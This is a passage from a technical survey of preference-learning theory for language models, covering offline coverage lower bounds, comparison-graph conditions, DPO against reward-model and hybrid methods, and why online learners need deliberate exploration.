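Real datasets usually contain a few examples of almost everything, so it is more useful to consider a rare c. Let c appear in a fraction 1/C of the n comparisons, always against a or b. Let its reward be Δ in the first world and −Δ in the second, with the rewards of a and b still 0.

Only the comparisons with c can tell the worlds apart. In each of them c wins with probability σ(Δ) in the first world and σ(−Δ) in the second. The KL divergence between those two label distributions is

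Δ · (2σ(Δ) − 1) ≤ Δ²/2.

Divergences add up over independent comparisons, so the whole datasets differ by at most nΔ²/(2C). Pinsker's inequality turns this into a statement about behaviour: the probability of any event differs between the worlds by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is (Δ/2)·√(n/C). This limit also applies to the learner's average probability of answering c. Write p₁ and p₂ for that probability in the two worlds. The losses then add up to

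Δ(1 − p₁) + Δp₂ ≥ Δ · (1 − (Δ/2)·√(n/C)),

and the larger loss is at least half of that. The bound holds for every Δ, and Δ = √(C/n) makes it largest. In one of the two worlds the learner then loses at least

¼ · √(C/n).

Guaranteeing an average loss of at most ε in both worlds therefore takes at least C/(16ε²) comparisons.

| Share of comparisons that involve c | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
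| 1 in 10 | 63 | 250 | 6,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,250 | 25,000 | 625,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 625,000 | 2.5 million | 62.5 million |

In the middle entry, about 25 of the 25,000 comparisons involve c. The hard case has Δ = 0.2, where c wins 55% of its comparisons in one world and 45% in the other, and 25 comparisons are too few to reliably tell the two worlds apart. The bound is nearly tight, because a learner that takes a majority vote over c's comparisons gets its worst-case loss down to 0.05 with roughly 46,000 comparisons in total, less than twice the minimum.

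Rarity increases the number of samples needed by about as much when labellers give numeric scores as when they make comparisons. For one-step problems, Jiang and Xie derive an upper bound of order C/ε² on the number of scored samples needed to estimate one policy's value to within ε. The pessimistic guarantees for comparisons also grow in proportion to C, so no other offline method can improve on that dependence in the worst case.

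Zhu and colleagues apply the same argument to many prompts at once. Each prompt has a common response and a rare one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Data from one prompt doesn't help at another, so the learner's loss grows with the number of prompts, which is proportional to the number of features d. For large enough n, every learner loses at least a constant times Λ·√(d/n) on some problem in the family. Here Λ measures how poorly the data covers the best policy's features, and Λ² corresponds to C.

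### Comparisons have to link the responses

Sampling each relevant response often is enough with numeric scores, but not with comparisons. Suppose there are four responses, a, b, c and z. Half of the dataset compares a with b, and the other half compares c with z. The labels show that a is better than b by 1 and c is better than z by 1. If a has reward 1, c could have reward 2, which makes it the best response, or reward 0, which makes a the best. Labellers choose between c and z in the same way in both cases, so the earlier calculation applies again and every learner loses at least 1/2 in one of them.

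Each of the four responses fills a quarter of the places in this dataset, so no policy has a density ratio above 4. By that measure the data have global coverage. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call single-policy coverage arguably the weakest assumption that allows the best value to be learned accurately from rewards. This dataset satisfies it for every policy, and learning is still impossible. The guarantees based on density ratios exclude this case by assuming that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. With independent draws from these four responses, on average half of the pairs would contain one response from each group.

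Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe the condition with a graph. Each response is a node, and an edge joins two responses if the dataset compares them. The weight of the edge is the fraction of comparisons spent on that pair. If v assigns a number to each response, the graph's Laplacian matrix L satisfies

vᵀLv = sum over edges of (weight) · (v(y) − v(y′))².

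This is zero exactly when v takes the same value at both ends of every edge. Adding such a v to the rewards does not change any label probability. In a connected graph, v must be constant, and adding the same number to every reward is harmless. In a graph with two pieces, v can also raise the rewards in one piece relative to the other, as happened with c and z. Shah and colleagues assume a connected graph throughout, because otherwise no amount of data determines the rewards. For a language model, the graph has to be connected only within each prompt, since a policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt.

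When responses share features, the matrix M of feature differences replaces the Laplacian. Zhu and colleagues note that the two coincide if every response has its own feature. A null direction of M is a vector v with v · (φ(y) − φ(y′)) = 0 for every pair in the data, so moving the reward weights along v changes no label probability. This matters only if it changes the reward difference between two responses that the policy must choose between. In one of their examples, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature's weight, but the choice between them doesn't depend on that weight because both have the same value for that feature. A coverage measure that uses the raw features would diverge here, so they subtract a reference vector first.

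Che lists a common condition for offline learning from rewards, which requires the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance to stay above a positive constant. In the four-response example, with a separate feature for each response, the covariance matrix for single responses meets this condition because all its eigenvalues are 1/4. The matrix for feature differences has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0 and 0. One zero corresponds to adding the same constant to all four rewards, which is harmless, and the other corresponds to the gap between the groups.

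Offline methods also need many comparisons when the link between two groups of responses is weak. If only a fraction 1/C of the comparisons compare a response in {a, b} with one in {c, z}, only those show which group is better. The same derivation then gives a minimum of C/(16ε²) comparisons in total, even though every response is common. Shah and colleagues bound the error in the rewards by a multiple of 1/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. When the link is weak, λ₂ is roughly proportional to the share of comparisons that cross it.

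Even in a connected graph, the choice of pairs can greatly affect the error. For 100 responses with nearly equal rewards, comparing each only with its neighbours in a chain gives a total squared error about 34 times as large as spreading the same number of comparisons over all pairs. Shah and colleagues find that, with well-chosen pairs, comparisons and numeric scores give errors that differ only by a constant factor.

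### When the data suffice and the rule fails

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ask in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* whether models get worse during offline training because the dataset lacks information or because the algorithm uses it poorly. The two-world argument is a case of missing information, while Zhu and colleagues' example of a greedy learner that never improves is a case of a poor algorithm.

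Their example has four responses with a linear reward. The weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second.

| Response | Features | Reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with b |
| b | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a, 1 with c |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 with b |
| z | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The best response, z, appears in no comparison, but the data still cover it because z differs from c exactly as a differs from b, and the dataset compares a with b n − 1 times. The data barely cover the first feature, whose weight depends on the single comparison of b with c. In that comparison, b wins with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. When b wins, the maximum likelihood estimate gives the first feature a positive weight, which puts a above z and b above c. The greedy learner then answers a or b and loses at least 1.

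For large n, the expected loss is close to 0.27. A pessimistic learner that measures every response against c discounts a and b because their advantage depends on one label. It therefore chooses between c and z.

Huang and colleagues give an example with both kinds of failure. The reference policy produces a safe response, with reward 1/2, half the time. It also produces two rare responses, each with probability 1/(2n). One has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. All other responses have reward 0. For large n, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, and then no learner can tell which one is good. No learner can therefore reliably match the best response, though matching the safe one should be easy.

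DPO can do worse than even the safe response. With both long shots missing, the two possible rewards fit the labels equally well, and the estimate may settle on the wrong one. For n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the resulting policy picks the bad long shot 69% of the time and falls 0.34 short of the safe response. With the chi-squared penalty and β = 0.01, the policy picks the bad long shot at most 1% of the time. A larger β doesn't help DPO, because it keeps the policy too close to π_ref. In a slightly larger version of the example, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/ln n, whatever the value of β. With the chi-squared penalty, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n.

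Another experiment compared DPO with a version that uses a chi-squared penalty. Both methods trained a small language model on the same fixed set of summarization comparisons, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. At a standard setting (β = 0.05, one pass through the data), they performed about equally, with win rates of 56.5% for the chi-squared version and 55.8% for DPO. With β = 0.005 and four passes, the chi-squared version won 51.6% of the time and DPO won 0.5%. Because both methods had the same labels, DPO's collapse came from its training rule.

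### Preferences that no reward explains

These results depend heavily on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes it possible to learn about one pair from comparisons of another. Models with weaker assumptions allow less of this inference. In the noisy sorting model, the better response wins with the same fixed probability however large the gap is. Suppose that probability is 75%, and that b and c each beat a 75% of the time but are never compared with each other. The comparison graph is connected, and under Bradley–Terry we could infer from the labels that b and c are equally good. Under noisy sorting, one of them beats the other 75% of the time, and we cannot tell which from the labels. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that for many connected graphs, the error in this model stays above a positive constant however many labels are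 collected.

If preferences can run in cycles, there may be no best response at all. The usual goal is then a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. For this goal, Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough, even if the learner knows that one of just two preference models is correct. Their example again has four responses. Among a, b and c every comparison is a tie, which means that labellers split evenly. The worlds differ only in how z does:

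| Opponent of z | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| a | tie | z always wins |
| b | z always wins | tie |
| c | z always loses | z always wins |

No reward can produce either column. In the first, c always beats z and z always beats b, yet b and c tie.

The reference policy answers a or b with probability 1/2 each, so every label in the dataset is a fair coin toss in both worlds. Nothing beats a in the first world and nothing beats b in the second, so the data cover an unbeaten policy in each world, with a density ratio of only 2.

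The learner still can't find it. Suppose its policy gives the four responses probabilities π(a), π(b), π(c) and π(z), and define a rival's margin as how much more often it wins than loses. In the first world z has a margin of π(b) − π(c) and c has a margin of π(z), so the strongest rival's margin is at least the average of those two. In the second world z has a margin of π(a) + π(c). Adding the two worlds gives at least

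½(π(b) − π(c) + π(z)) + π(a) + π(c) = ½(1 + π(a)) ≥ ½.

So in one of the worlds, some rival has an average margin of at least 1/4, which means it wins at least 62.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure failure by twice the margin and prove that this quantity is at least 1/8 for every n. The direct sum gives a lower bound of 1/2.

If a reward existed, a tie between a and b would mean that z beats both or neither, and the learner could safely answer with either one. With cyclic preferences, the learner can infer nothing about z from the tie. It would need to see each candidate compared with its possible rivals, so the standard remedy is unilateral coverage, which requires the data to cover the unbeaten policy paired with every rival. *REBEL* (2024) adopts this condition for general preferences and conjectures that it is necessary when no reward is assumed.

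The unilateral coverage condition comes from the theory of multiplayer games, where the learner looks for an equilibrium. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that in these games, too, comparisons that cover only the equilibrium are not enough. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes unilateral coverage as both necessary and sufficient.

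"Necessary" here means necessary in the worst case. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) notes that a bound can require less coverage on easier problems, and proves one that requires coverage of only the rival that looks strongest under optimistic estimates. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* gives a similar result for comparisons. In that result, a well-covered rival can replace a stronger one that the data don't cover, but the difference between them is added to the bound. Huang and colleagues' algorithm succeeds if, for every policy, the data cover some response that does nearly as well against it as the best response. Their lower-bound example fails even this weaker condition, since only z reveals that b is weak in the first world.

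Wu and colleagues' theorem for general preferences needs only data that cover the reference policy. This is consistent with the above because the theorem concerns a contest with a KL penalty, which excludes z since π_ref never produces it.

### New comparisons, but not necessarily live ones

These lower bounds show that some datasets lack the information a learner needs, but not that the learner has to collect it step by step. Ten well-chosen pairs would have settled the jumper example whether they were collected beforehand or during learning, and comparisons of c with a would do the same for the two-world example.

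Often a developer can also see what is missing without any labels, because the comparison graph and the matrix of feature differences depend only on which pairs the dataset contains. Zhu and colleagues suggest an exploration rule that always compares the two responses whose feature difference is most uncertain given the comparisons so far. That uncertainty doesn't depend on which response won, so a developer can compute the whole list of pairs before collecting any labels. Shah and colleagues' theory likewise applies to pairs chosen beforehand.

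Chen and colleagues treat learning in which the learner can sample any situation at will, and so has no need to explore, as a separate setting from online and offline learning. The lower bound of Kim and colleagues is also limited, because it rules out success only with pairs drawn from the starting policy. It does not settle what a better-chosen batch could do.

When there are many candidates, labels could still help the learner choose which comparisons to collect next. If a thousand responses are missing from the data, comparing each one ten times takes 10,000 comparisons. A learner that reads the labels as they arrive could reduce that number by dropping clearly worse responses early. It might not need to read the labels one at a time. Yin and colleagues describe low-adaptive exploration, in which the learner changes how it collects data only a few times, as a middle ground between offline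 and online learning.

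## Offline training against on-policy generation with the same labels

Two developers with the same stored comparisons can end up with very different models if one runs DPO and the other fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses a method such as PPO to improve the policy on its own responses. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish whose responses a model trains on (its own or someone else's) from whether fresh interaction continues during training. In those terms, the second developer's method is on-policy in its responses but offline in its human labels. Song and colleagues (2024) proved that the reward-model method needs weaker coverage than DPO.

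### How DPO can put probability on an unseen response

In a version of the jumper example, π_ref assigns probability 50% to each of y₁ and y₂ and 0% to y₃. The rewards of y₁ and y₂ are 0 and 1, and β = 1. The best policy then assigns 26.9% to y₁ and 73.1% to y₂.

A DPO policy π implies a reward, β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Song and colleagues assume that this implicit reward has an average squared error of at most ε_dpo on responses from π_ref. This assumption favors DPO because it fixes the constant, which preference labels can't determine.

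Now suppose the implicit reward is 0.05 too low on both y₁ and y₂, so that ε_dpo = 0.0025. This multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.951.

| Response | π_ref | π* | Policy with implicit rewards 0.05 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.256 |
| y₂ | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.695 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.049 |

The missing 4.9% of the probability must go to y₃, the only response left. The KL penalty then contains the term 0.049 · ln(0.049/0), which is infinite, so the policy's value is minus infinity however good y₃ is.

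More labels would not help, because all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₂. The DPO loss therefore depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which is 2.72 for both policies. A policy that answered y₃ 99% of the time would have the same loss if it kept that ratio. The probability moved to y₃ is only 4.9% because of the generous assumption about the constant, and it grows as the penalty weakens. At β = 0.05, the same error of 0.05 moves 63% of the probability to y₃.

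For IPO, Song and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the learner minimizes the expected loss exactly, as it could with unlimited labels. Minimizing this loss also fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, so the resulting policy can still have a value of minus infinity.

Both results show that some policy with a good fit is very bad, but not that training will find it. A neural network shares parameters across responses, so training on y₁ and y₂ might lower the probability of y₃ as easily as raise it.

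The infinite loss also depends on π_ref giving y₃ a probability of exactly zero, which a language model almost never does. Suppose instead that π_ref generates y₃ once in a million tries. The policy in the last column then falls short of the best one by 0.51 if y₃ has reward 0, and by 0.41 if y₃ has reward 2. These losses are finite but larger than the 0.12 by which π_ref itself falls short, so training has made the policy worse.

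With every response possible, global coverage holds, and Song and colleagues show that it is enough for DPO:

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ O(C_glo · √ε_dpo),

where C_glo is the largest density ratio that any policy can have against π_ref. The proof is the greedy argument from earlier, with C_glo in place of both density-ratio coefficients. In the one-in-a-million example C_glo is 1,000,000, so the bound is of order 50,000. The best policy's value is only 0.62, so the guarantee is true but useless. Xiong and colleagues similarly doubt that a fixed dataset can cover enough for DPO to reach the best policy when the model is large.

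### What the reward model changes

If the reward model has the same error, 0.05 too low on both y₁ and y₂, the policy that maximizes estimated reward minus the KL penalty is exactly π*. The shared error cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1, and y₃ gets zero probability because it has zero probability under π_ref.

To turn this into a theorem, Song and colleagues assume that every estimated reward lies between −R′ and R′. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes estimated reward minus the penalty. It does at least as well by that measure as π_ref, which pays no penalty:

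(average r̂ under π̂) − β · KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ (average r̂ under π_ref).

The two averages differ by at most 2R′, so

KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The learned policy therefore lies in a ball around π_ref, and the data only have to cover the policies in that ball. Song and colleagues call this local KL-ball coverage. It requires that every policy within a KL divergence of ε_kl from π_ref has a density ratio of at most C(ε_kl). With ε_kl = 2R′/β, and an average squared error of at most ε_reward for the reward model on responses from π_ref, they prove

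J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ O(C(ε_kl) · √ε_reward).

The best policy must also lie in the ball, which it does if the true reward obeys the same bound R′. Since the ball is a subset of all policies, C(ε_kl) never exceeds C_glo, and the guarantee is never worse than DPO's.

C(ε_kl) may not be much smaller than the global coefficient, though. Take R′ = 1 and β = 1, so the ball has radius 2, and let π_ref give y₃ with probability one in a million. A policy in the ball can give y₃ about 18% of the time, which makes C(ε_kl) about 179,000, more than a sixth of the global coefficient. Song and colleagues note in a remark that a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large density ratios, and they assume that C(ε_kl) is reasonably small.

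The policies this method can output have a density ratio of at most e^(2R′/β) = 7.4, the tighter limit derived earlier. When β isn't small, the bounded reward therefore gives a much stronger result than the KL ball does.

The number of samples needed can also grow more slowly as the error ε shrinks. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that under KL-ball coverage it grows like C/(βε), whereas Song and colleagues' bound implies C²/ε² when the squared reward error falls like 1/n.

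### What differs between the two sides

Both methods learn from the same human comparisons, so the theorem shows a difference between two ways of training, not between two ways of collecting data. The lower bounds for missing coverage applied to every learner, but this negative result applies only to DPO and IPO. A learner that returned π_ref unchanged would beat a value of minus infinity. The pessimistic offline learners described earlier would too, since they avoid y₃ because no comparison involves it.

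The reward-model analysis also assumes bounded rewards, which the DPO analysis does not. Song and colleagues concede that their counterexample would make the reward-model route fail too if the estimated reward of y₃ were unbounded. Their second construction shows how easily this could happen. Suppose π_ref gives some response probability 10⁻⁸ and the learner overrates that response by 100. The average squared error on the data rises by only 10⁻⁴, yet at β = 1 the optimal policy for this estimate gives the response almost all of its probability. A bound of R′ = 1 on the rewards rules out an error this large.

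They defend the assumption on practical grounds, since developers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's scores, but there is no equally natural bound on the ratio π/π_ref. That is reasonable, though DPO can get the same protection in another way. Song and colleagues show that DPO has the same guarantee as the reward-model route if it first discards every policy with a KL divergence above 2R′/β. The protection therefore comes from limiting how far the policy moves, measured over all the responses it might give rather than just those in the dataset, and enforcing that limit takes no labels.

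It does not require exploration either, contrary to the explanation in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. The survey also misstates the theorem's condition. It defines partial coverage as coverage of the best policy alone, but the theorem assumes coverage of the whole KL ball.

Generating new responses adds no information about people's preferences if the reward model learned only from the stored comparisons. In the two-world example, the reward model's scores for c have the same distribution in both worlds, so the final policy still loses at least 1/2 in one of them, however often PPO generates c. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point with the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information to it.

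The inequality doesn't apply when the reward model has learned from other comparisons, or when the labeller is a person or another model with knowledge of its own. Many reported gains from "online" training come from a reward model trained on more comparisons than the offline method had. These experiments measure the combined effect of the extra data and the training method.

### HyPO: adding unlabelled samples to DPO

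If DPO fails because it limits the policy only on stored responses, the natural repair is to measure the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, does this. It maximizes

(DPO objective on stored comparisons) − λ · KL(π‖π_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of stored comparisons and computes the DPO gradient. It then draws fresh responses from the current policy (two per prompt in the experiments), checks how much more likely each one is under the policy than under π_ref, and uses those ratios to push the KL divergence down. Nobody labels the fresh responses, and there is no reward model. In theory λ comes from the limit 2R′/β, but R′ is unknown, so in practice the developer tunes λ.

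Song and colleagues prove the same guarantee for the version with an exact limit on the KL divergence as for the reward-model method. In 2024 they tested the practical version on TL;DR, a dataset for summarizing online posts, with two sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models. Both methods made one pass over about 93,000 comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the results on 600 held-out examples. The figures are averages over three runs.

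| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in KL divergence is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where each method's standard deviation was about 2.5 points. When both methods trained the larger model for five passes over the data, HyPO also kept the policy closer to π_ref.

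A second experiment fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the average score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO but was 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO also had a penalty on response length, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the KL term. One pass on eight GPUs took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO.

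HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the summarization task. Song and colleagues think this may mean their theory doesn't fully explain why the reward-model approach works, and suggest that a learned reward function may generalize better than a policy.

### Competing explanations of the measured gap

Experiments with shared labels find a performance gap, and researchers disagree about its cause. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, attribute it to on-policy sampling. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for people and used it to relabel four public datasets. On each dataset, the offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those labels. The on-policy method trained a preference model of the same size as the policy on the same labels,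 then used it to label pairs that the current policy generated. Both methods used the IPO loss.

The golden model then judged the results on 2,048 prompts. The on-policy method generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best performance was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two.

Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage explained the gap by saving every pair the on-policy run generated, with its labels, and training a new policy on those pairs offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the on-policy run. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations. They conclude that coverage alone can't explain the gap and that the order of the pairs matters.

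This is weaker evidence against Song and colleagues' explanation than it seems. The shuffled pairs cover the responses that the on-policy run visited, but a policy trained offline may come to produce other responses, and the IPO loss does not prevent this. Two other results from Tang and colleagues are also consistent with an effect of coverage. With a simpler loss, which only raises the probability of each winning response, training on the shuffled pairs matched on-policy training. And as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and on-policy training shrank on two of the three tasks.

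Tang and colleagues also varied the responses in the offline dataset. Training on pairs from a highly trained policy, relabelled by the golden model, barely improved on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. *InCo-DPO* (2025), however, found that the better source of responses depended on the model. It compared pairs from the model being trained with pairs from a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. DPO worked better with the stronger model's pairs for a version of Mistral-7B without preference training, but with the model's own pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had more training.

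A different explanation is that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. Swamy and colleagues first prove that the two routes have the same solutions, whatever the coverage or the number of comparisons, if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and both training problems are solved exactly. This does not contradict Song and colleagues, who bound the reward model but not the policy, so that the two represent different sets of functions.

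In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, on-policy generation beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points, even though they made the two sides as similar as they could. They used Pythia models and TL;DR, with a reward model that started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. For the on-policy side, they sampled 25 responses per prompt and ran DPO on the pairs formed by the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The gap was about the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons. Since both sides applied the same KL regularization, they argue that the regularization problem Song and colleagues identified can't fully explain the gap.

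Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge well from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn to write well. They tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. The on-policy advantage shrank to about 1 point when the summaries were two words long, and it disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge can't compute without knowing that summary.

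Coverage could explain the two-word result just as well, because there are far fewer two-word summaries to cover. The word-overlap result is harder to explain by coverage, since the responses were as long as before. That result supports the view that the on-policy method does better only when the reward model learns something useful that the policy missed.

Some theoretical evidence also suggests that a separate reward model learns faster. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a linear problem with d features, of which only k affect the reward. DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted to be sparse has an error of order (k log d)/n, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features and 10 that matter, these rates are roughly 1,000/n and 69/n. The reward model does better because it uses the sparsity,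 which the DPO policy's implicit reward doesn't preserve.

Shi and colleagues show that, given unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as the reward-model route when the policy class contains the best policy but the reward class doesn't contain the true reward. When the reward class is adequate and the policy class is too small, the reward-model route does at least as well as DPO, and even a version of DPO that keeps collecting accurate preference labels on new responses may not match it.

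Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to measure how much of the gap the reward model accounts for when no new responses are generated. Their method, DP3O, fits a separate preference model to the stored comparisons and uses it to estimate the probability that each stored response beats the other response in its pair. It then runs DPO on the same pairs, with a mixture of the original label and this probability as the target. A near-tie therefore changes the policy less than a clear win does.

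The experiment used a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with labels from a golden reward model based on Mistral-7B. The policy and the preference model both started from the same Pythia 2.8B checkpoint. Iterative DPO, the on-policy method, ran for three rounds. In each round, the preference model picked the best and worst of several new responses, and the policy trained on those pairs. The table gives win rates averaged over two baselines, first with the golden model's labels and then with some of those labels flipped at random.

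| Method | New responses | Normal labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | no | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With normal labels, DP3O closed about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O and iterative DPO as comparable, which is too generous for a difference of 4.7 points. DP3O's gain over DPO can't come from on-policy sampling, because DP3O never samples. Results were worse when a DPO-style policy, rather than a separate preference model, supplied the probabilities.

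The remaining half could come from on-policy responses or from choosing the best and worst of several candidates, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues accept that on-policy data are probably part of the explanation.

They attribute the preference model's advantage to its smaller size. It adds an output layer with one weight per hidden dimension, whereas the implicit model reuses the language model's output layer, which has that many weights for every word in the vocabulary. In a test with randomly flipped labels, the implicit model could memorize the labels but the preference model could not. Their theorem bounds the error of either model by 2 · ln(N/δ)/n, where N is the number of candidates in its class, so a smaller class has a smaller bound. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that the implicit model must learn more slowly.

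One finding by Tang and colleagues does not fit this account well. They found that separate preference models judged pairs more accurately than policies of the same size. But among their offline policies, the ones that judged pairs better did not write better responses, whereas DP3O did better than DPO at both judging and writing.

The columns with flipped labels show the effect of a faulty preference model. At 45% flipped, the labels carry very little signal. Iterative DPO's win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third, because each round trained on new responses labeled by the same faulty model.

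## Why online collection needs deliberate exploration

The on-policy methods compared so far generated their own responses but took their labels from a model trained on stored comparisons. Suppose instead that reliable labellers compare every pair the current policy produces. The learner may still never generate a response it needs to have labelled.

### A good response that the policy almost never gives

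Suppose a prompt has two responses, a with reward 0 and b with reward 2, and π_ref gives b with probability exp(−1/β), which is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1. The best policy multiplies π_ref's odds of b by exp(2/β), so it gives b 99.995% of the time. Its value is 1.0 (a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of 1), while the value of π_ref is almost 0.

Online DPO is the simplest online learner. In each round it draws two responses from its current policy, gets a label, and refits the policy to all the comparisons so far with the DPO loss. It starts from π_ref, so both responses in the first pair are almost certainly a. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so for this pair it equals ln 2 for every policy. The pair therefore does not move the policy away from π_ref, and both responses in the next pair are almost certainly a again.

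Until b appears, the online dataset has the same distribution as an offline dataset drawn from π_ref. On average it takes 22,000 draws, or 11,000 comparisons, to see b once. After 10,000 comparisons there is still a 40% chance that b has never appeared, and the learner loses 1.0 in every round until it does. At β = 0.05 the average wait is about 240 million comparisons.

A learner that asked labellers to compare a and b directly would need very few labels. Labellers prefer b 88% of the time, so a majority vote over five comparisons is wrong only 1.4% of the time.

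*Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves that for every β below (ln 2)/8, about 0.087, there is a two-response problem on which, with constant probability, every policy Online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best one by at least 1/8. The proof uses rewards of 1 and ½, and a reference policy that gives the better response with probability exp(−c/β), where c is at most 1/8.

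The theorem guarantees failure for about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01, about 260 at β = 0.02, and only 6 at β = 0.05. These numbers are less extreme than those in the example above, whose β lies outside the theorem's range. Small values of β do occur in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project found values of about 0.01 to 0.02 best. But β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

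### Which learners the lower bounds cover

The theorem is about Online DPO. Because the learner's policy equals π_ref throughout, the proof also covers offline DPO and iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of pairs from each policy. It does not cover every learner that samples from its own policy. In the proof, the learner chooses between only two policies, π_ref and the best policy, which fit the a–a comparisons equally well, and it breaks the tie in favour of π_ref. A learner that broke the tie the other way would choose the best policy immediately.

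Later work describes the result more broadly. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, restate it as a minimum number of labels for Online DPO, of order

min{C, exp(R/β)},

where C is the coverage coefficient of π* for data from π_ref and R is the range of the rewards. In the original proof C is roughly exp(c/β), so the two versions are compatible.

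They also prove a theorem for every learner in a certain framework. The learner can find out about a response, including its features, only by sampling it from π_ref or from another policy in a linear family. Each policy in the family reweights π_ref by exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β) for some direction θ. The feedback is a numeric reward instead of a comparison. Any such learner must either collect rewards for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

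min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}.

The proof uses a problem with one good response that is hard to find. A policy in the family is unlikely to produce it unless θ points in almost exactly the right direction, and searching for that direction takes a number of tries exponential in d. Drawing from π_ref until the response appears takes about C draws. With β = 0.05, at least 8,000 features and C of at least 22,000, the bound is of order 22,000 draws.

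This theorem is about the number of generated responses rather than the number of labels. Foster and colleagues stress that good coverage is needed only to keep computation low, and that few labels can suffice without it.

| Source of the lower bound | Learners covered | What must be large |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploratory Preference Optimization* | Online DPO and, by the same proof, iterative and offline DPO | labels |
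| Foster and colleagues | every learner that must sample a response to find out about it | generated responses |

The distinction matters because generating a response usually costs much less than having a person judge it. SpannerSampling, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues, uses this by drawing many pairs from π_ref and requesting feedback only when a pair's feature difference is still uncertain, given the pairs already labelled. In the two-response example, a pair of identical responses has a feature difference of zero, so the algorithm discards it. It would generate about 22,000 responses, but the first pair it sent for labelling would contain b.

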